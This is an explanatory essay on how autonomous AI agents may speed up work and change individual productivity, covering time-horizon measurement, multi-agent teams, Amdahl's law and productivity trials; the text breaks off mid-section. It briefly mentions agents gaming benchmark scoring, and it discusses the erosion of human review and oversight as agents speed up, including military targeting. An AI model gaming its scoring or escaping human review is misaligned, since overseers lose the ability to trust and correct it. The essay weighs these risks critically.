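# How autonomous AI agents could speed up social and economic change and alter what one person can do

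## AI agents and what it means for the world to speed up

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human supervision. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write words and code, with a simpler program around it called a scaffold. A user states a goal, such as finding out why a website loads slowly and fixing it. The model replies with an action, the scaffold carries it out on a computer and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A chatbot may use the same model, but it answers one message and then waits, so the user has to do tasks such as running a test or sending a letter.

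Companies now use agents for programming, research and office work, and their spread has prompted three large claims: that events will happen faster, that one person will accomplish what used to take a team, and that society will come to depend on agents as it depends on electricity or payment networks. People often make these claims together, but they rest on different evidence. All three depend to some degree on how much work an agent can do alone.

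### Autonomy and the time horizon

An agent's autonomy depends on the length of its task, what it may do without asking, and how often a person checks on it. These factors can vary independently. For example, an agent might spend a day on a mathematical proof inside an isolated computer, with almost no freedom to act despite the long task. An agent with authority to pay invoices can make a payment in seconds that may be hard to undo.

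The commercial promise of AI agents lies mostly in how people check their work. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, describes it as inspecting the result at the end instead of following every step. He adds that in a long project an early mistake can spoil later decisions before anyone notices, so the agent has to find and correct its own errors. Developers have also built systems in which the agent consults a person at certain points during the work. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model of that name, which it announced in September 2026, to fill routine gaps from context, ask when an answer could change the outcome, and wait before important decisions. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model can send a person a question and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

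Task length is the aspect of autonomy with the best-known measure, called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated chance of success, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The hours indicate how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs, which is usually several times shorter than the human time on tasks the agent gets right.

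The procedure, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. Contractors with about five years' experience on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. The agent then tries every task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the agent's 50% horizon, the curve can take the form

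P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which puts the 80% horizon at *h* divided by 4^(1/k). A steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together, but the real curves are gentle. As tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first is more than five times the second, which implies a *k* of about 0.8.

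Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, which explains part of the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. The rest of the gap comes from differences between tasks of equal length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks so short that it can usually complete even the awkward kinds.

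The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) notes that the curve used to calculate it has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the results for short and long tasks separately. Improvement on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the calculated 80% horizon, even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

The early figures are already out of date. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025. In March 2026, the estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is given as a lower bound because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those.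 Within weeks, agents could do nearly all 228 tasks.

The newest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November 2026 that added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at the newer rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the older one.

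The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the length of any given horizon, such as "a working week". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. This is a bigger concern for the November suite, where most of the human times are estimates.

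Agents can handle much longer tasks in tests than in the work people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own estimates of how often agents completed research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on research tasks of about two hours, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He gives four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's test tasks, but about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments.

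Some of the discrepancy comes from definitions. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and a specialist who knows it would need much less time. METR also built most of its tasks so that a program can score them, while a company's researchers give agents whatever work they have. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Outside software, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though from very different levels. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that none met its standard for an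 employee. The working-week figure therefore applies to tidy software tasks with checkable answers. On messier work, agents manage much less alone, though the share they finish has also risen quickly.

### Three claims that can come apart

Longer horizons make all three claims more plausible, but none of the three entails another.

If a handful of laboratories ran millions of agents on drug design and materials science and let nobody else use them, events would speed up. Hospitals, regulators and rival firms would have a stream of new developments to deal with. But an ordinary person could do no more than before, and daily life would carry on if someone switched the agents off.

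Individuals could also become much more capable without events speeding up. An agent might let one person do work that once needed a team, such as building software, keeping a firm's books or preparing a lawsuit. If an opponent also has an agent, much of the advantage cancels out, and a lawsuit between them still ends in one judgment. Other gains affect only the user, as when someone writes a program that nobody else will use.

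Customers have relied on infrastructure such as payment networks for decades without becoming powerful because of it. A society could come to depend on agents every day for bookings, billing and benefit claims, and still change slowly. Infrastructure often slows change because everyone who connects to it has to stay compatible with everyone else.

Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Researchers could test the claim about events by counting consequential changes, the claim about individuals by comparing what one person produces with and without agents, and the claim about infrastructure by checking what stops working when the agents stop.

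In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagined a world in which what used to take ten years takes one. He expects very small groups of people to have the capabilities of a corporation with more than 10,000 employees, and he reports doing in minutes work that would once have taken him weeks. He also expects machines to replace people as the source of most autonomous actions in the world, so that machines "that we only lightly control" increasingly shape people's surroundings.

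| Date | About the world | About his own life |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to matter greatly for science and, potentially, for the spread of bioweapons | AI systems manage some parts of his life on their own |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | He makes massive changes to his career, mostly through discussions with an AI system |
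| November 2027 | Autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars; several companies of people and AI earn hundreds of millions to billions | He spends more time on science fiction that AI writes for him than on the regular kind |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin useful work alongside human tradespeople | He has learned an entirely new skill from an AI tutor |
| December 2028 | AI systems design their own successors autonomously | AI helps him to a conceptual breakthrough that changes the course of his life |

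Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. A company's revenue is recorded, but the Nobel prediction may take decades to settle because the committees often wait that long to award a prize. The first prediction's date has already passed, but Clark's description of AI in biology as "highly relevant" is too vague to be clearly proven wrong.

Clark argues that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology because some further progress is already on its way. Performance has grown somewhat predictably with computing power and data, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities to train future systems. He offers much less support for the claim that capable systems will transform society. His evidence comes mainly from his own habits and from inside Anthropic, one of the places best placed to use agents. He observes that even there, people now spend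 their time checking the agents' output and often slow the agents down. Clark has a stake in the technology's success, but he also thinks that slowing its development would probably be good if the world could do it in a coordinated way.

The last entry in the table differs in kind from the rest because it describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help more. Clark believes this could begin within two years of his lecture. If it did, the other developments in the table would probably arrive before their listed dates.

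### What "faster" can mean

Latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given time. The pace of events is the number of consequential changes society must respond to in a given time. People talking about AI "speeding things up" can easily confuse these three, but one can improve without changing the others.

Latency has been measured directly. Digitalic reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a set of simulated office tasks, compared with about 75 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often.

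Throughput can grow much faster than that, because one person can start several agents at once. At OpenAI, the agents' daily work per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 eight-hour working days, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents side by side. Some of that agent time will have gone into failed attempts, so useful output rose by a smaller, unknown factor.

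Running agents in parallel can increase throughput even when it makes latency worse. A programmer who needs two hours to do a task by hand might set four agents to work at once on four such tasks, each of which takes them three hours. Every task then takes longer, but the programmer finishes more than two and a half times as many in the same period. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how this disrupted METR's trials of AI assistance, which had compared the time developers took per task.

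Suppose an architect's office uses an agent to assemble planning applications, and a better model cuts the job from 75 minutes to 40. The town's planning committee still meets once a month and decides ten cases. If the office files more applications because each one takes less time, its throughput rises and the committee's backlog grows, but the number of new buildings the neighbours have to get used to stays the same. Conversely, a hundred times as many people might attempt something that used to require a specialist, each working no faster than the specialist did, and the rest of society would have far more to respond to.

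The idea that change might outpace people's ability to absorb it long predates AI agents. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler used the title phrase to describe the stress and disorientation of people who undergo too much change in too short a time. He argued that the rate of change affects individuals regardless of its direction, so even welcome changes wear people down when they come close together. He drew on the work of the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had scored life events such as marriage, bereavement or a new job by how much adjustment they require, and had linked high totals to later illness.

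The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa later distinguished three kinds of acceleration in *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005 and in English in 2013. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production, and covers both latency and throughput. The acceleration of social change, the closest of the three to the pace of events, means that habits, jobs and institutions go out of date sooner. Rosa measures it by how long past experience remains a reliable guide to the future, a period he thinks has been shrinking. The acceleration of the pace of life is an increase in the number of things a person does or experiences in a day.

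Rosa was puzzled that technical acceleration, which should give people free time, so often comes with a shortage of it. He explained that the total time an activity takes is the number of times people do it multiplied by the time each instance takes. If a tool halves the time per message but people send three times as many, they spend 50% more time on messages than before. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once, and their days had very likely become fuller.

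## How agents finish work sooner

Agents speed up work in several ways, some of which cut latency while others only raise throughput.

### Where the speed comes from

A language model reads and writes far faster than a person. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark describes starting several research agents before a hike and returning to finished reports on subjects such as solar panel prices and the adoption of seatbelts. The agents had read thousands of papers, and he thinks each report would have taken him about a week. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on nine writing and programming tasks. Working alone, it delivered about 17 words of finished text or code per second, or roughly 1,000 a minute. Most people type about 40 a minute, even when they already know what to write. Agents therefore finish work sooner, though by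 less than the typing speeds suggest, because they also wait for programs to run and pages to load, and they repeat steps that fail.

Agents can also work through nights and weekends. A 40-hour job that an employee starts on Monday morning takes until Friday. An agent working at the same speed would finish it before dawn on Wednesday, so each job takes fewer days and more jobs get done. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small OpenAI team built without writing any code by hand, and reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Working overnight depends on the agent not having to stop and ask for permission. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user who has to approve every command can't start a large task and walk away.

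Starting a second copy of an agent takes moments, while hiring a second employee may take months. Copies that work on separate jobs finish more jobs in the same time, but each job takes as long as before. Copies can finish a single job sooner only if someone can divide it into parts that don't depend on each other.

Agents can also save time by avoiding hand-overs between specialists. A software fix that needs an hour of work may take a week to reach users if it waits a day or two each for a tester, a manager, a programmer and a reviewer. Lopopolo describes an agent that, from one instruction, reproduces a reported fault, fixes it, tests the fix, answers comments and adds the change to the product. Because the work doesn't wait between steps, the fix reaches users sooner even if no step gets faster. He warns that this relies on tools the team built for this product, and that other projects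 shouldn't expect it without a similar investment.

Finally, agents can adopt a better method sooner than people, who have to teach it to each other. A rule in an agent team's shared files applies to every agent from its next run. Lopopolo's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They wrote their standards down as rules, and agents now look for violations in the background and propose corrections. Sharing procedures this way mainly raises throughput, but it also cuts latency when an agent first attempts an unfamiliar job, because nobody has to train it. Bad habits spread the same way, and Lopopolo's agents also imitated the weaker code they found in the project.

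Lopopolo estimates that all this let the team build the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. That figure is a guess, since nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI benefits from a high figure because it sells the tool.

### Millions of copies at many times human speed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes that a company could run millions of copies of a future model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These figures are part of his definition of "powerful AI", which he thinks could be one to two years away or considerably further.

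Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Amodei bases his estimate of millions of copies on the size that observers expected these chip clusters to reach by about 2027. He does not explain how he arrived at his figure for the copies' speed. That figure is loose, because elsewhere in the essay he says that AI systems operate hundreds of times faster than people, and then that his imagined country takes ten actions for each human one.

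Running more copies and running each copy faster also draw on the same supply of chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one H100, a widely used AI chip, can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, and that all the world's computing power could run about 100 million. A million such workers would need about 100,000 chips, which is plausible for one company. But if each copy did the work of 100 people, a million copies would need all the computing power in Todd's worldwide estimate. More chips and more efficient models will raise that total, but more capable models may need more computing power per copy. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may respond too slowly for them to work at full speed.

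### Many agents on one job

Amodei supposes that the copies could work on unrelated tasks or join forces as human colleagues do. Unrelated tasks are easy to divide among agents, but on a single job, extra agents help only with parts that can be done at the same time. If an agent doing the accounts has to close the books for March before starting on April, adding a second agent, or a thousand, would not get the work done sooner.

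Even a job that does divide takes extra time to divide. Lin and colleagues identify two costs. Each agent has to work out things that the coordinating agent already knows, and then someone has to reconcile the pieces, which may use different names or formats. A team finishes sooner only if

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ > max(t₁, …, tₙ) + C_explore + C_align

where the *t*s are the times the parts take and the two *C*s are the time the team spends on rediscovery and on reconciling. One agent needs 40 minutes for four ten-minute parts. Four agents need ten minutes plus the two costs, so they lose if the costs come to more than half an hour.

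Teams of agents are often slower than a single agent. Of the six existing multi-agent systems in the test, only one produced finished text faster than a single Claude Code agent. Lin and colleagues' system splits work only where it predicts a clear gain, and it finished 2.6 times faster than the single agent at about the same quality, as graded by another model. For a mathematics reference book, it worked best to write six chapters in parallel and then the four appendices one after another, because the appendices had so many cross-references.

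A team of agents gains more over a single agent as the number of separate parts grows, but the slowest part and the time spent on checks reduce that gain. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) compares a team with one agent at repairing sets of modules. If checks took no time, the team would overtake the single agent somewhere between four and eight modules. At 32 modules, it would reach 90% of the repairs 4.6 times sooner and the last one 3.6 times sooner, at about twice the cost. With 60-second checks, the team's lead at eight modules shrank to 4%.

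Extra agents sometimes improve the result without finishing the work sooner. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), raising the limit from two agent programmers to eight improved the scores and increased the cost from $199 to $429, but the 16 projects still took about 13 hours in total. Agents in large teams can also interfere with each other's work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a project on which eight agents made competing changes to the same module because the managing agent no longer divided the work cleanly. Faster work may also be less complete. On one program in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), Claude Code's agent teams took 8% of the time of step-by-step work, but their code passed an average of about 16 of 375 tests, compared with 59 for the step-by-step work.

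In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared how often teams and single agents succeed with equal computing effort, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 81% higher than a single agent, because one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. On a planning game in which each move depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent made one object in the game in three steps, while a team unnecessarily assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

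Those were small teams of 2025 models, but *PACE* (November 2026), a broader synthesis, reached a similar result. In 358 comparisons, teams trailed a single attempt by one agent by about three percentage points on average, and did better in 37% of the comparisons.

By contrast, Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its team of research agents beat a single agent by 90% in internal tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and the number used explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from using more computing power. That can still be worth paying for, since a single agent can make good use of only so much computing power at once. Its reliability also tends to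 fall as the record of its work grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs that decline against what is lost at each hand-over, and shows that for some long tasks, splitting the work becomes worthwhile beyond a certain length, while for others it never does.

By autumn 2026 companies were using much larger teams of agents on mathematics. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents solve a famous problem in a few days. Anthropic had 1,000 agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), this took 28.7 hours, while a September attempt with dozens of agents took 11 days. The larger team also had a newer model and 47 results from the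 first attempt, so its size accounts for only part of the ninefold speedup.

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, one component of the proof, determined when the whole proof was finished. About 750 agents broke it into 2,418 smaller problems, nested up to ten levels deep, and completed it 18 minutes before the proof was done. So many agents could work on it because Lean accepts or rejects each piece without human review, an automatic check that few other kinds of work have.

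### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the American computer architect Gene Amdahl described how the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the whole. He had computers with many processors in mind, but the arithmetic applies to any project whose steps follow one another. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes to the steps that get faster, and *s* is the factor by which they speed up, the whole project speeds up by

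S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 60 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. Those 60 days shrink to three, but the 40 days of human work remain, so the project takes 43 days and the speed-up is 2.3. If the agents then doubled their speed, the project would still take 41.5 days. Even if they finished their share instantly, the project would take 40 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5. In general, if agents take over a fraction p of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − p).

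| Share of the work that agents do 20 times faster | Agents' days | People's days | Total days | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 40 | 43 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 9.75 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 100 |

When agents do 60% of the work, a manager saves far more time by giving them a larger share than by making them faster. Raising their share to 80% shortens the project by 19 days, while doubling their speed shortens it by a day and a half.

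The formula also covers teams of agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) replaces *s* with the number of agents multiplied by an efficiency factor for coordination. If agents can divide up 80% of a job and coordination leaves them 80% efficient, two agents speed it up 1.4 times, four agents 2.2 times and eight agents 3.1 times. The speedup can't exceed five times, however many agents are added. These figures assume that efficiency stays the same as the team grows, which is optimistic because agents on larger teams often get in each other's way.

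Amdahl's law assumes that the project's size is fixed and that people and agents take turns. People can finish sooner than the law predicts by reviewing early chapters while agents write later ones. They can also take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human judgment on unfamiliar questions as the part that doesn't speed up, makes the second point using Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. More processors, or more agents, let people do more routine work in the same time. That raises throughput, but a customer waiting for a particular decision waits as long as before.

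### The pressure to take people out

As *p* rises, the remaining steps are mostly people deciding, approving or answering questions. A one-day approval takes up 1% of the original 100-day project. Once agents do 90% of the work, it takes up 7% of the shortened project. At 99%, it takes up a sixth and is the only human step left. The approval still takes one day, but it now looks like the obvious step to cut.

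In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou writes that on a busy day at his company he has between five and twenty agents at work, and each finishes in a couple of minutes and then waits for him to decide something. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI found that people couldn't check the product as fast as agents changed it. The engineers handed almost all reviewing to other agents and made human review optional, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That makes sense for software with a few hundred internal users, where a later change can repair most mistakes, but it would be a poor rule for payments or drug doses.

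Anthropic made a similar change for its customers in August 2026, when new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans began letting an automated check judge the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who adopted this mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 14% of the dangerous commands the researchers planted, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work.

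Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same fatigue but conclude that work should be designed around the reviewer, with deliberate pauses, rotation and practice. They argue that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs. Anthropic's figures are good evidence against approving routine commands one by one, but much weaker evidence about larger decisions. In the company's own data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people still exercise judgment on those decisions.

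Competition makes every delay more harmful, because the harm depends on how fast the other side moves. In computer security, for example, *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. This time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Spending a day reviewing a repair carried little risk when attackers needed a month, but now the system may still be open when the first attack arrives. If defenders drop the review and attackers respond by automating more of their own work, both sides end up with less control, and perhaps neither gains a lasting lead.

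The US military has turned this reasoning into policy. The Department of War set out its AI strategy in a January 2026 memorandum, one of three described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend). According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

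Later that year, in the war between the United States and Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and rank targets. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at such speeds and should redesign it instead of abandoning it. Critics raised the same concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

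The Cipher Brief notes that a human reviewer who repeats an AI system's analysis before approving it gives up most of the time the system saved, while one who doesn't may add very little. One way around this is for people to make the decisions earlier. Automated air defences already engage targets without anyone approving each shot, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. In terms of Amdahl's law, the human judgment then happens before the task being timed, so it doesn't limit the speedup. This works for situations that people can foresee well enough to write rules for, and incoming missiles are far easier to describe in advance than most targets in a war.

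## What one person can do with agents

A lawyer who has an agent review contracts does familiar work faster. The same agent might let the lawyer build an app without knowing how to program. With ten agents running, the lawyer would spend the day giving instructions and judging results, as a manager does. These are three kinds of productivity gain, each with its own limits, and researchers have carefully measured only the gain in speed.

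### Speed, skill and management

Clark's research reports are familiar work that agents did faster. He thinks each would have taken him about a week. He has summarised AI papers in his newsletter for about ten years and co-founded the AI Index, Stanford's annual report on AI progress, so he knows how much reading one good graph takes. In his Oxford lecture, Clark described having an AI system go through his archive and draw graphs from the measurements in the papers he had cited. He then saved the procedure as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse, and asked for 20 more graphs. The agent read a few hundred papers to make them, and some of the graphs used benchmarks he had never seen. He still reads the papers behind the graphs that interest him.

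Clark now uses the same skill to make graphs about biology. That is a different kind of gain, because biology isn't his field, so he is less able to tell a good graph from a misleading one.

Building software is a clearer example of people getting work done that they couldn't manage before. In *Import AI 441*, Clark describes asking an agent to build a search system for his newsletter archive. He had tried for several years with Claude's help, giving up whenever he hit an obstacle. In under an hour, the agent copied the site, downloaded the software it needed and built a working search tool with its own interface. Small programs like this suit amateurs because the result is easy to test. Someone who could never have written the search tool can still look for an old article and see whether it comes up, but they can't check a tax return or a diagnosis this way.

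Professionals also use AI to work outside their specialties. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they described succeeding at technical tasks beyond their usual expertise (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). They could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, mainly the tedious part. Managers there have since returned to programming, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that their code contributions doubled. It makes little sense to measure how much AI speeds someone up at a task they couldn't do before, which is one reason most trials study people at their own jobs.

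The clearest case of a person managing agents is an Anthropic alignment research experiment in which one person directed nine agents. According to Clark, the person set some of the initial directions and the agents did the research. He expects this arrangement to become normal. The experiment shows that one person can run such a team, but without a comparison to the same researcher working alone or with nine human colleagues, it is hard to say how much the agents helped.

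In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Jason Crawford argues that managing agents will take much less skill than managing people, because nobody has to recruit agents, settle their disputes or replace them when they quit. That seems right about the personal side of management, but someone still has to decide what the team should do and notice when it has gone wrong. Crawford also wants managers to challenge their agents' advice, verify facts and hold regular audits.

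### Trials in programming

The best-known trial of AI assistance ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They had worked on the projects involved for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use it. METR compared the actual times with the forecasts, which corrected for any difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks.

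In one study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old, on code they already knew extremely well. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect people believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect, because most current figures on individual uplift (the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output) still come from asking people.

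METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new ones (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. These were often the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.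 It now considers the method unreliable and is redesigning it. The problem will be hard to fix, because fewer people will agree to give up agents for half their work as agents become more useful.

Epoch AI instead looked at finished work. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. By these estimates, 41 core contributors went from producing more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something simpler. The estimates also varied between models, and for a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

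METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to try to separate the speed of their work from its value. If a researcher had an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, the work would be much faster, but it would add little value if the researcher would never have bothered with a dashboard otherwise. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Asked in the same way about other dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

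Even the lower figures may be inflated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

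### Evidence from other work

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the trial outside programming that bears most directly on whether one person can replace a team. In it, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. On average, individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Technical and commercial staff normally favoured solutions from their own side of the business, but those with AI proposed a more even mix. These results support both the gain in speed and the gain in skill. However, the participants used a chatbot in a short workshop, and judges graded their proposals, so the results can't show whether one person could carry a product through to sale.

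The newest figures cover agents and ordinary office work, but they come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, not a trial. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, code contributions per engineer grew 5.1 times, contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, and deals per salesperson 1.7 times.

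Because the figures follow the same people, better hiring at Anthropic can't explain the increases, but those people may have had more work to do. Customers were eager to buy from Anthropic that year, which helps salespeople close more deals with or without an agent. The contracts may also have become shorter or more alike. The sales figure is the smallest of the three, perhaps because a sale depends on the customer's decision and staff still make the sales calls themselves.

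### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared product, on average, as in 2021–2024. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the size of the overstatement.

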